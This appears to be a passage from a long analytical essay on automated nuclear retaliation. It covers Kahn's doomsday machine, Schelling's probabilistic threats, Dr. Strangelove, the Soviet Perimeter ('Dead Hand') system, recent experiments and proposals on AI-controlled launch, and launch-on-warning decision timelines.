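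He would have objected to the machine even without the computer. If leaders could reliably control whether the device went off, a few people would hold the power of life and death over the entire world, and he did not think the American or NATO governments would spend billions of dollars to create that power. He believed most decision-makers, if forced to choose, would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack or make concessions that amounted to surrender than buy the machine.

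Kahn was at first wary of discussing the doomsday machine in case some colonel issued a formal requirement for one. To his surprise, everyone rejected it. But people were much more comfortable with a milder version he called the Homicide Pact Machine, in which a failure of deterrence would automatically mean that each side destroyed the other. This version has many of the same drawbacks, and its chief advantage is that people die by the enemy's weapons instead of their own. Kahn thought it dangerous precisely because some people no longer found it bizarre. According to the magazine's introduction, the orthodox view by 1960 was that any nuclear war would be instant, total and unstoppable, and Kahn invented the doomsday machine to show what that view implied.

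### What certainty adds and what it costs

A simple calculation shows how much a machine could improve on human retaliation as a deterrent. Suppose an attacker would gain G from his attack and lose L if the victim retaliated, and he puts the chance of retaliation at q. His expected loss is qL, so he is deterred if qL is greater than G. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 100, any q above 1 per cent is enough to deter him.

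If an attacker stands to gain 1 from an attack and to lose 100 from retaliation, an even chance of retaliation gives him an expected loss of 50, which is enough to deter him. A machine that made retaliation certain would raise the expected loss to 100, but it would change his decision only if he would otherwise have been more than 99 per cent sure of escaping retaliation.

The conclusion depends on the gain being small compared with the loss. A government that believes its enemy is about to strike compares attacking with being attacked, not with peace. If it values striking first at 60 on the same scale, q must exceed 60 per cent, and a machine might make the difference. Missile submarines that the attacker cannot find might also make the difference, and they leave the decision to people.

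The danger of the machine is that it might go off when nobody has attacked. Suppose the chance of this is 0.5 per cent a year. The chance of getting through 40 years, roughly the length of the Cold War, without a false trigger is then 0.995^40, or about 0.82, so the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the error rate of a doomsday machine.

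If a doomsday machine prevented every deliberate attack but had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of going off by mistake, it would reduce the total risk of catastrophe only if the chance of a deliberate attack without it was more than 0.5 per cent a year. The threshold should be higher still, because the machine would kill everyone and an ordinary nuclear war might not. But people can also start a war by mistake, and a machine that replaced them would remove that risk. The case for automation is therefore strongest for a country whose forces would probably not survive an attack and whose human chain of command is unreliable.

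### Schelling on commitment and chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling defined a threat as an assertion that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. Nobody will believe a man who threatens to blow up himself and a companion if the companion doesn't close the window, unless he has left himself no choice. Schelling called a threat a "surrender of choice", and the other side has to know about it.

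So far this agrees with Strangelove, but Schelling also asked how large a threat needs to be. Suppose the opponent gets 0 if he complies, 1 if he defies the threat and escapes punishment, and minus X if he is punished. The threat works if the probability of punishment is greater than 1/(1 + X). In the example above, the attacker gains 1 and loses 100, so X is 99 and the threshold is again 1 per cent.

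Schelling saw good reasons to keep the probability low. A threat that fails to deter must be carried out or abandoned, and it may also be carried out by accident before anyone has defied it, as a robber's gun may fire while the victim is reaching for his wallet. If the risk of accident grows in proportion to the size of the threat, the best threat is the smallest one that deters.

Suppose a country values keeping a small ally at 1, losing it at 0, and a nuclear war at minus 99. If it guarantees war in response to an invasion, and this brings an 18 per cent risk of accidental war, its expected result is 0.82 minus 17.8, or about minus 17. Giving up the ally would be far better. If it instead threatens a 2 per cent chance of war, and the risk of accident falls proportionally, to 0.36 per cent, the expected result is about 0.64. The threat is still above the 1 per cent needed to deter the invader.

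A government cannot credibly announce that it is 2 per cent willing to fight. Schelling argued that if it says it may or may not retaliate, it encourages the enemy to guess that it won't. The final decision has to be partly outside the government's control, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Troops in a disputed territory can create such a threat, because a small war may grow into a large one through panic, confusion or a false alarm even though neither government wants it. Schelling compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper, where a person may slip despite trying not to. Someone who threatens to capsize a boat and drown everyone in it is not believable, but he can rock the boat and create a risk that it will capsize.

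Schelling imagined an automatic device, a little black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and has a known probability of provoking total war. Its owner shows the Russians that it will keep running until they meet his demands and that he cannot stop it. Because the box starts working at once, the risk has to be small. A 1 per cent chance of war each week adds up to nearly 10 per cent after ten weeks.

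Schelling thought the box might be less risky the more automatic it was, because the enemy would have less reason to prolong the danger by testing the owner's nerve. He and Strangelove therefore agree about the value of giving up control, but they disagree about certainty. In Schelling's analysis, a threat usually doesn't need to be certain, and making it certain is usually too dangerous for whoever makes it. The box still lets a machine decide to start a nuclear war, and Kahn's objection also applies to it, since no one could intervene if the wheel stopped at the wrong place.

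### General Ripper and the secret machine

Kubrick based *Dr. Strangelove* on *Red Alert*, a 1958 thriller by Peter George that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had praised as one of the "niftiest little analyses" of real nuclear strategy. In the film, General Jack D. Ripper, who commands an American air base, believes that fluoride in drinking water is a Soviet plot. He orders his B-52 bombers, already in the air two hours from their targets, to attack the Soviet Union. He can do this under Plan R, a form of predelegation that allows a senior officer to order retaliation if an attack has killed his superiors.

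The crews set their radios to accept only messages with a three-letter code that only Ripper knows. Trying every combination would take two days. President Merkin Muffley brings the Soviet ambassador into the war room, telephones the Soviet premier, and offers to help him shoot the bombers down. He then learns that the Soviets have buried a set of cobalt bombs that will explode if a nuclear weapon strikes their country, or if anyone tries to disarm them. The fallout would make the earth's surface uninhabitable for 93 years.

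Ripper shoots himself. Mandrake, a British officer at the base, works out the recall code from the general's doodles, and the Air Force recalls the bombers. Only Major Kong's aircraft misses the message, because a Soviet air-defence missile has wrecked its radio. Kong bombs a target, and the doomsday machine destroys the world.

Schelling had listed ways a threat might fail whatever its size, including three that occur in *Dr. Strangelove*. The threatener may commit himself but fail to make this known. The opponent may have very unusual preferences, or may be unable to comply for reasons the threatener doesn't know.

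The Soviets have kept the machine secret because the premier wanted to announce it at the Party Congress the following week. Strangelove protests that the whole point is lost "if you keep it a secret". In the terms of the worked example, secrecy leaves the American estimate of q unchanged, so the machine adds no deterrence, but the risk of a false trigger begins as soon as it is switched on. If the Soviets had announced the machine before connecting it, the delay would have weakened their deterrent only if the Americans had found out about it.

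An announcement might not have stopped Ripper. He uses his attack as a commitment device against his own government, expecting the president, faced with certain Soviet retaliation, to join in with everything he has. General Buck Turgidson, the president's chief military adviser, urges Muffley to do just that. A known doomsday machine would have made this plan suicidal, which would matter to a calculating officer but perhaps not to one who attacked because he believed fluoridation was a communist plot. The announcement would more reliably have helped earlier, by giving the American government a strong reason to abolish Plan R.

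President Muffley does everything he can to comply, but the machine retaliates anyway. Schelling observed that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it carries an implied promise not to destroy him when he complies. The Soviets cannot keep such a promise because their machine responds to an explosion, and its sensors cannot detect who ordered the attack or whether the president is trying to call it off.

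The designers could have lowered this risk by setting a higher threshold. The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* is set off by the single bomb dropped from Kong's stray aircraft, whereas Kahn's imaginary computer waited for five explosions. But an enemy who knew the threshold was five could explode four bombs without setting off the machine.

The Soviets could also have given the premier a way to cancel the retaliation, which he would certainly have used after speaking to Muffley. The machine would still have deterred an enemy with little to gain and everything to lose, because, as the calculation above shows, such an enemy does not need to be certain of retaliation. The best argument for making the device irrevocable is that a real attacker might hope for the same mercy, since the premier would gain nothing by letting the world end. A way to cancel would indeed have brought back the doubt that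 the machine was supposed to remove, but deterrence did not require removing it, and doing so took away the Soviets' last chance to correct a mistake.

A country can make retaliation more likely without a doomsday machine. Schelling's article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* describes accidental, false-alarm and "mischief-inspired" attacks as real dangers and stresses the importance of forces that can survive an attack. A government with such forces can take an hour to find out whether it is dealing with an enemy or with a rogue officer like General Ripper.

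### Police robots in *The Day the Earth Stood Still*

Thirteen years before *Dr. Strangelove*, Hollywood had presented irrevocable automatic punishment as a good idea. In Robert Wise's *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), an alien named Klaatu lands in Washington with a powerful robot called Gort. At the end of the film he explains that the other planets created a race of robots to police them. The robots have absolute power in matters of aggression, which their makers cannot revoke, and they act automatically at the first sign of violence. The planets now live without armies. If the people of Earth carry their violence into space, the robots will reduce Earth to a cinder. Klaatu does not call the system perfect, but he says it works.

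His arrangement avoids several of the Soviet machine's faults. He has crossed space to announce it, so nobody is likely to provoke the robots out of ignorance. One police force covers all the planets, which avoids the race between rival codes that Kahn predicted nine years later. The punishment also falls on the aggressor, although on Earth it would also fall on billions of people who had not attacked anyone.

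*The Day the Earth Stood Still* also has a safeguard that Klaatu's speech leaves out. He has warned a woman named Helen Benson that Gort might do terrible damage if anything happened to him, and has taught her some words to say to the robot. When soldiers kill Klaatu, she says them and Gort stops. The robots' makers may be unable to abolish them, but a person can still interrupt one of them. This works because Klaatu has shared the code, whereas General Ripper in *Dr. Strangelove* tells nobody his. The earlier film never deals with how the robots would distinguish an attack from an accident, a question central to the plot of *Dr. Strangelove*.

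### Testing automated threats on British MPs

Experiments can partly answer whether an automated threat would frighten real people more than an ordinary one. In *Delegating Destruction*, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2026) tested this on members of the British public and Members of Parliament. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. Their scenario stops short of the end of the world, and the threat supports an invasion instead of deterring one.

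Participants read that in 2030 Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version of the scenario, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO action. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the artificial intelligence system is switched on.

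The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public, each of whom read one version of the threat. Those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average than those who read the ordinary one. They were also less willing to defy the threat, with 20 per cent strongly opposed to using missiles or aircraft, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Overall support for defying Putin still stayed between 42 and 47 per cent.

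The original wording explicitly gave the final decision to a computer, not Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this might exaggerate the effect, since a real system could include an override. They removed the sentence and its counterpart in the other version, then repeated the study in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. Participants again found the automated threat more believable. The difference in willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

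The third study, in October 2024, involved 117 MPs. Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. MPs were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat, but they did not find it more believable. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases.

This result does not fit well with Strangelove's argument that a machine deters by making retaliation more certain, because the MPs became more cautious without thinking retaliation more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, and unwilling to gamble when nobody could reason with a computer. They also suggest that MPs may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down from an unprecedented threat. If uncertainty explains the result, the MPs were responding to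 something closer to Schelling's threat than to Kahn's machine, but the study did not test this directly.

In the first study, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of a mistaken Russian launch by over 13 points. MPs saw no significant difference. Fear of accidents could put a government off building such a system, but Schwartz and Horowitz note that it might also help a government that has one, since an opponent who fears an accident has another reason to give way. Automation did not significantly increase the public's general sense of threat from Russia or its support for military spending, perhaps because both were already high after any nuclear threat.

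The experiments probably overstate how well such a threat would work, because participants knew for certain that the system existed and was on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a general-audience article, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove this. It would not show an enemy its source code, for fear of revealing a weakness, and it would have a strong reason to bluff, since a machine that people only believe exists brings the same advantage without the danger. They think the claim would be more convincing from an autocrat who distrusts his own army, or from a leader who is losing a war. They also call the changes in attitude that the experiments measured "meaningful but modest".

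Neither publication recommends automation. Schwartz and Horowitz call it extremely dangerous and say that NATO countries should avoid it but prepare for an adversary who finds the advantage tempting. They advise nuclear-armed states to strengthen their second-strike forces, which would give them less reason to automate out of fear of decapitation. Kahn expected neither superpower to build a doomsday machine. Apart from morality and simple repugnance, his main reason was that both were broadly content with the world as it was. Schwartz and Horowitz worry most about a discontented government, like Russia's in the Estonia scenario.

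## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation without leaders

Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985. It was built to send a launch order to Soviet missiles after an attack had killed or cut off everyone entitled to give one. Its Russian nickname, Mertvaya Ruka, means Dead Hand. Many writers use "Perimeter" and "Dead Hand" interchangeably, but some keep "Dead Hand" for a fully automatic trigger. Retired Soviet officials have disagreed since the early 1990s about whether that trigger ever existed.

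### Fear for Moscow

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union stationed SS-20 missiles within range of western Europe, and NATO prepared to deploy American Pershing II missiles in reply. The journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) is one of the main accounts of Perimeter, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders really began to fear decapitation in this period. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay by Beudot that relies heavily on Hoffman's book, gives a Pershing's flight time to Moscow as six minutes. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who dealt with the defence industry, was interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon-funded study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995). He thought the Pershings could only be meant for the leaders in Moscow, because most Soviet missile silos were out of their range. He said his department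 regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty all night.

Eisenhower had dealt with the same danger by giving generals permission in advance. Blair (2014) wrote that predelegation was unacceptable in a political culture of control from the top, so the Soviets dug deep bunkers and automated retaliation instead. Soviet leaders were also frail. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) retell a general's story in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* about a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, who had to push a button, trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country when Perimeter went on duty, spent much of his time in hospital. Beudot argues that a system outside the normal chain of command also covered the period between one leader's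 death and the next leader taking over.

Work began in 1974, when a secret government decree assigned the Yuzhnoye bureau in Dnipropetrovsk to design a special rocket, according to RBC's explainer on the "Dead Hand". The government feared that an enemy would both bomb and jam its ordinary communications. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, was later assigned to perfect what West Hawaii Today (2012) called a troubled, "partially automatic" system. He became the most important witness to how it worked.

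### From switch to launch

Somebody in authority first had to switch the system on. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the newspaper article that brought Perimeter to public notice in the West, described the General Staff sending a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that normally stopped lower ranks from firing. The station could then work alone. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book by Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, attributes this step to the supreme commander, the country's leader. He would probably give permission early in a conflict, together with a preliminary command that connected the links between headquarters and the missiles.

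Sensors then watched for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil by measuring ground shock, light, radiation and air pressure. Other equipment checked whether the line to the General Staff still worked. Thompson's Wired article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) describes these checks as a chain of four if/then tests, which the blog Isegoria (2009) and HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* reproduce. If a bomb seemed to have hit but the line was open, the system waited between 15 minutes and an hour. It shut down if no more signs of attack arrived, because living commanders could order a launch themselves. If the line was dead, authority to launch passed at once to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

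In Hoffman's account, as Beudot reports it, three officers sat in this bunker with a checklist. They could fire the command rockets once they had confirmed that the leadership had given permission in advance, that contact with the leadership had been lost, and that the sensors had registered a nuclear attack.

A command rocket carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, the rocket would broadcast the launch order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could launch on receiving the signal, without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers could probably receive it too, directly or through relay stations.

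The Soviets tested the chain on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair wrote that a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. RBC reports that the command rocket took off from near Polotsk, in Belarus, but otherwise agrees. The test showed that a rocket could launch another missile from a great distance, but not how much people would have to do beforehand in a war.

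### Who took the last step

Hines and his colleagues interviewed several men who had been close to the project, and their answers do not fit together.

| Witness | Position | What he said about the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | It existed. Once someone switched it on in a crisis, sensors would fire the command rockets and nobody need push a button |
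| Vitalii Kataev | Party official for the defence industry | It existed, but worked only after leaders had released a block on firing |
| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser to the chief of the General Staff | The Soviets explored such systems, thought them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped |
| Viktor Surikov | Missile engineer | He and his staff designed it, but the military leadership turned it down |

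According to Kataev's account, summarised in *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), the command rockets could be launched in two ways. The central command could launch them itself if it detected an attack and had no time for the normal procedure, or it could release the block and let the sensors trigger the launch.

Surikov's story is the oddest because it involves another witness, Korobushin. In 1993 Surikov told Hines that his institute's director and the party secretary for military industry had approved his design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff from September 1984, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Nine months earlier, Korobushin had told Hines that the Dead Hand was in place and ready. Korobushin was answering a question about an American plan for limited nuclear strikes, which he called futile, and he had some reason to make the Soviet reply sound as formidable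 as possible. He may also have been describing the part that was automatic, the launch of the silo missiles, although his remark about the button goes further than that.

Blair based his 1993 article on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. He wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was "totally automated". According to Khodorkovsky's *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026), Yarynich, one of Blair's sources, later clarified that people in the bunker made the final decision. Blair and Yarynich agreed that people were in the bunker but differed over whether their role was to work the equipment or to make a choice.

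Later writers mostly sided with Yarynich, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they also relied on him. Thompson interviewed him, Hoffman quotes him, and the chapter in Podvig's book cites his writings and Blair's among its few sources.

An internal memo from 1985 is stronger evidence. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's defence industry department, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would activate in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig published the memo on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006). Belyakov had no reason to exaggerate for foreigners, and he would hardly have complained about the lack of such a system if the missile forces had just put one on duty.

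The Soviets did consider automatic launch. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, the original plan let leaders activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, the command rockets would launch automatically. Leaders could cancel the launch if the warning proved false, but it would go ahead if they were killed. The planners dropped the idea because they might be unable to stop the sequence. According to the Kirkus Reviews review of Hoffman's book, some officers had wanted a computer in charge because they worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience. McKittrick makes the same argument in *WarGames*.

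### A machine's conditions and three officers' choice

On the four-step scale, the plan the Soviets dropped belongs at "acts unless stopped", because the rockets would have flown if everyone did nothing. Korobushin's version belongs there too if Moscow could still cancel the launch, and at "acts unstoppably" once contact was lost. Perimeter as Yarynich described it belongs only at "recommends", because the equipment signalled that the conditions were met and no rocket would fly unless the officers acted.

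Those officers held a kind of predelegated authority, whatever Soviet leaders thought of predelegation. Eisenhower had left his generals to judge whether the conditions for using such authority were met, but under Perimeter the officers' permission took effect only when the equipment registered that they were. This protected against an ambitious or panicking officer, but it also meant that the men who had to decide knew little beyond what the equipment showed them.

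Sensors that detect explosions are less prone to false alarms than satellites that detect launches. When an American interviewer asked Korobushin about earthquakes, he replied that the system was normally switched off. Even during a crisis, an earthquake could have caused a false alarm only if the line to Moscow was also broken. But the sensors would have registered a Chinese warhead in the same way as an American one, and the duty officers, with no line to Moscow, would have had little means of finding out who had sent it. Johnson had removed the same fault from American standing orders in 1968.

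Hoffman thought that well-drilled officers would naturally push the button if the checklist was complete. Yarynich hoped they might not, and considered the bunker crew a last chance to say no. "What's the point in doing it if half the globe is already wiped out," he asked, in a remark Beudot quotes from Hoffman's book.

Perimeter also removed many chances to stop a launch. In the 1970s, according to Podvig, whose story Khodorkovsky repeats, the central command post sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one command post followed the procedure, because most of the commanders suspected an error. In exercises, Beudot reports, many officers rang headquarters to check that a launch order was genuine. Once Perimeter's command rockets were flying, these people would have no part in the launch, because the missiles in the silos needed no crews. A mistake by the three officers would therefore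 have been much harder to correct than a mistaken order that went through dozens of sceptical commanders.

### Did it calm anyone?

Two Soviet veterans, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that Perimeter made war less likely. In a passage that WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes, they maintained that it was never a traditional doomsday machine and that the Soviets had built it to deter themselves. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

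A leader with an uncertain report of incoming missiles may launch because he expects to lose the ability to do so later. If he switches on Perimeter and waits, retaliation remains possible. Suppose he counts a mistaken launch as a loss of 100 and a failure to answer a real attack as a loss of 50. If waiting would mean no retaliation at all, he does better to launch once he is more than 67 per cent sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter gives him an 80 per cent chance of retaliating after he has waited, his expected loss from waiting through a real attack falls to 10, and he should wait until he is 91 per cent sure. The numbers are invented, but a better chance of retaliating later would raise the threshold whatever numbers were used.

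The system could calm Soviet leaders even if the enemy did not know about it, provided that the leaders knew about it and trusted it. Dr. Strangelove's complaint about secrecy applies to deterrence, which secrecy did weaken somewhat. Belyakov evidently recognised this problem, since he wanted to notify the adversary. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2009) used Strangelove's line about secrecy as the title of its response to Thompson's article.

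There is less reason to think Soviet leaders trusted Perimeter enough to rely on it alone. Blair wrote that the Soviets also adopted launch on warning, the hasty launch that Perimeter was supposed to make unnecessary. Korobushin was still describing a control system built to launch before American warheads landed, with an order that took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites. Surikov told Hines that the most knowledgeable leaders did not believe Soviet forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively. Podvig (2026) disagrees about the main plan, writing in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that since the early 1970s Soviet forces had chiefly prepared to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

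The claim that Perimeter had a calming effect is also hard to test because Mikhail Gorbachev took office two months after the system went on duty, and relations with the United States soon improved. Nobody has produced a case in which a Soviet leader held back because he could rely on Perimeter. The best evidence for the effect is what men who built the system said more than twenty years later.

### The American rockets

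The United States had radio rockets first. Strategic Air Command ran the Emergency Rocket Communications System from 1963 to 1991, at first with small rockets in Nebraska and later with Minuteman missiles in Missouri. Officers would record a launch message, load it into a transmitter in the rocket's nose and launch the rocket. It would broadcast the message from space for up to about half an hour to crews who had lost their other links.

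The American rocket carried a radio, much like Perimeter's. But the American system had no sensors, and a failure of communications gave nobody new authority. Its messages went to people, who had to check the codes and turn their keys. If the underground crews were dead, officers in the airborne command post could fire Minuteman missiles by radio. This was closer to Perimeter's crewless launch, but it still required officers to carry it out.

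Soviet officers knew something about the American arrangements. Korobushin spoke of American flying command centres that used the president's recorded voice to activate launch commands, and said that in 1977 the Soviets had developed "a similar but better system". He may have confused the aircraft with the rockets, which did carry recorded messages.

Blair argued in 1993 that the real American counterpart to Perimeter was predelegation, which applied under much the same conditions. The Americans used less equipment and spread launch authority more widely. Soviet leaders feared disobedient generals more than American presidents did, so they chose equipment that kept generals from acting until contact with Moscow was lost.

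### "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'"

In August 2019 two American specialists in nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated response system for the United States in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article for the website War on the Rocks. They thought that faster and stealthier weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, would leave the existing system too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send out orders. They suggested that the United States might need a system based on artificial intelligence, with responses decided beforehand, that "detects, decides, and directs" the country's nuclear forces.

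The proposal goes further than its title suggests. Perimeter was meant to retaliate after the country's leaders had been killed, and it waited for nuclear explosions. Lowther and McGiffin worried that leaders who were still alive would respond too slowly, so their system would have to act on signs of an incoming attack. It would therefore give up the best safeguard in the Soviet design, the wait for proof that the attack was real.

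Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, rejected the idea in September 2019. He strongly supported using the technology elsewhere in the military, but said nuclear command was the one area where he paused, because a launch was the ultimate human decision.

Training a computer to recognise a missile attack would also be difficult, because there are no records of real ones and engineers would have to use simulations. Lowther and McGiffin were right that a president with six minutes has little time to think, but their proposal would take away even that time. Missile submarines deal with the same problem by letting him wait before deciding whether to retaliate.

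### Object 1335

General Sergei Karakayev, commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Adevărul's *PERIMETR, "Mâna Moartă" a Rusiei* quotes his interview with a Russian newspaper, in which he described a communications channel that used a command rocket to deliver the launch order when it could not otherwise reach some of the launchers. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin told officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems, however modern they already were.

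In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who was then deputy chairman of the Security Council, used the nickname to threaten Donald Trump. During a public quarrel, he reminded Trump on Telegram how dangerous the legendary "Dead Hand" could be. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to "appropriate" areas, according to Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la "Mano Morta"*. The Soviets had lost some deterrence in 1985 by keeping the system secret. Medvedev boasted about it openly, but gave no details that would help anyone judge how it works.

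In September 2026, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, the Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, founded by the exiled Kremlin opponent Khodorkovsky, published new evidence about a bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on more than two million Russian procurement documents, which showed that between 2018 and 2024 the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site, which it calls Object 1335. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system*, a Russian colonel wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trials.

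Podvig accepted that there had been a big upgrade but rejected the word "reactivated", because nobody had ever switched the system off. He saw no evidence that the basic principles of Russian command had changed, and he considered a command system that can survive an attack a normal part of running nuclear forces. Russian state media gave a similar account. Marina Esina (2026), in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported the modernisation as fact, based on the foreign investigation. Nikolai Belkin (2026), for the state broadcaster's Vesti site, quoted the commentator Alexander Kazakov, who said that Perimeter worked around the clock and had never been off.

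The most serious claim comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He wrote in a veterans' newspaper that Russia's leaders now had the technical means to retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. As Khodorkovsky explains the terms, only the automated mode leaves the final decision to a person. In the automatic mode, once leaders had switched it on, a machine would make that decision.

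Khalin was in a position to know, and the chapter in Podvig's book had already left open whether the Soviets had reserved a guaranteed-launch function for a superhardened bunker. But Khalin described a technical capability, and a country can install an automatic mode without planning to use it. Podvig maintains that no document shows the Soviet system ever working fully automatically. If Khalin is right, Russia has since built what Akhromeev turned down, and its leaders can choose in a crisis whether to leave the last step to the officers in the bunker.

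## Launch on warning and false alarms

The officers in Perimeter's bunker would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Launch on warning, by contrast, requires a decision before any warhead has landed, when the only evidence is sensor data. The president must still approve the launch, but his approval becomes a formality if he has no time to question the warning and nothing to check it against.

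### Where the half-hour goes

Setting the evidence beside each stage of Blair's timeline shows how little the president has to go on when he decides.

| Minutes after launch | Stage | Evidence of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Detection and assessment | Satellites only |
| 4–10 | Briefing the president | Satellites only |
| 11–17 | The president's decision | Satellites, with radar reports still arriving |
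| 17–27 | Order and launch | Satellites and radars |
| About 27 | First impacts | Nuclear explosions |

The president's deadline depends on how long his own missiles need to escape the attack. RAND analysts estimated in 1975 that Minutemen would reach high altitude about seven minutes after he decided, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). If the attacking missiles take 30 minutes, he must decide by the 23rd minute even if nothing goes wrong. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a group of radars in the far north, gave about 15 minutes' warning. A president who waited for the radars to confirm the satellite data would have eight minutes left, and officers would need some of that time to interpret the radar data and brief him. If he did not wait, he would have longer to think but would have to rely on the satellite data alone.

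Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, which made aircraft and missiles, were more pessimistic. They allowed 11 minutes for the crews to receive, check and carry out an order, and four more for decoding and transmission. On those figures, the president would have had to decide at about the moment the radars first detected anything. Blair, who had done the job himself, told the Archive that the crews needed three minutes at most.

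Estimates of how long the president would have to decide also vary. Robert Gates, a White House aide in the 1970s and later defence secretary, put the time at three to seven minutes in a passage reproduced in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) gives perhaps 10 minutes.

Missiles from submarines would leave much less time. In a 1981 Pentagon report's scenario of a Soviet attack on American forces already on high alert, the first strikes hit American command posts and communications three and a half minutes after the first missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time, so the president's option to launch on warning was mainly theoretical against an attack that began at sea.

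The president would also have had to choose what to strike. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, the Pentagon's official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, describes the handbook of choices that the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared for him. He could strike only nuclear forces, or other military targets too, or cities as well. He could also include or spare China, and hold back from attacking the government centres in Moscow and Peking. Exercises in the 1960s showed that leaders would have had to decide knowing little more than that a large number of warheads was on its way. In 1970 a panel reviewing the Pentagon doubted that any president could be sure an attack was in progress unless he already had confirmation of nuclear explosions.

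### How the option entered the war plan

American officials discussed launch on warning before they had equipment that could support it. In 1958 Robert Fearey of the State Department considered when the British and American governments could consult each other before retaliating. If sensors detected an attack, he thought, "there might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate. Two years later the planning board of the National Security Council was more sceptical. Because nobody could recall a missile, the board thought it essential not to fire on a false warning, and as Burr notes, it preferred an alarm system that would report actual nuclear explosions. The government leased one from Western Union, the telegraph company.

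Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, is said to have been furious when an Air Force general used launch on warning to justify a new warning satellite. A witness recalled him saying that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack. He turned the satellite down in 1962.

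Different groups kept proposing launch on warning because it would solve their own problems. In 1968 SAC's planners worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from launching. They thought firing on warning was the best military answer, though politically unacceptable. In 1969 opponents of missile defence, including Senator Albert Gore Sr, suggested launch on warning as an alternative way to protect the missiles. Lawrence Lynn, a White House analyst, wrote in rebuttal that one type of radar gave a false first report half the time, although the new satellites might produce only one false alarm a year.

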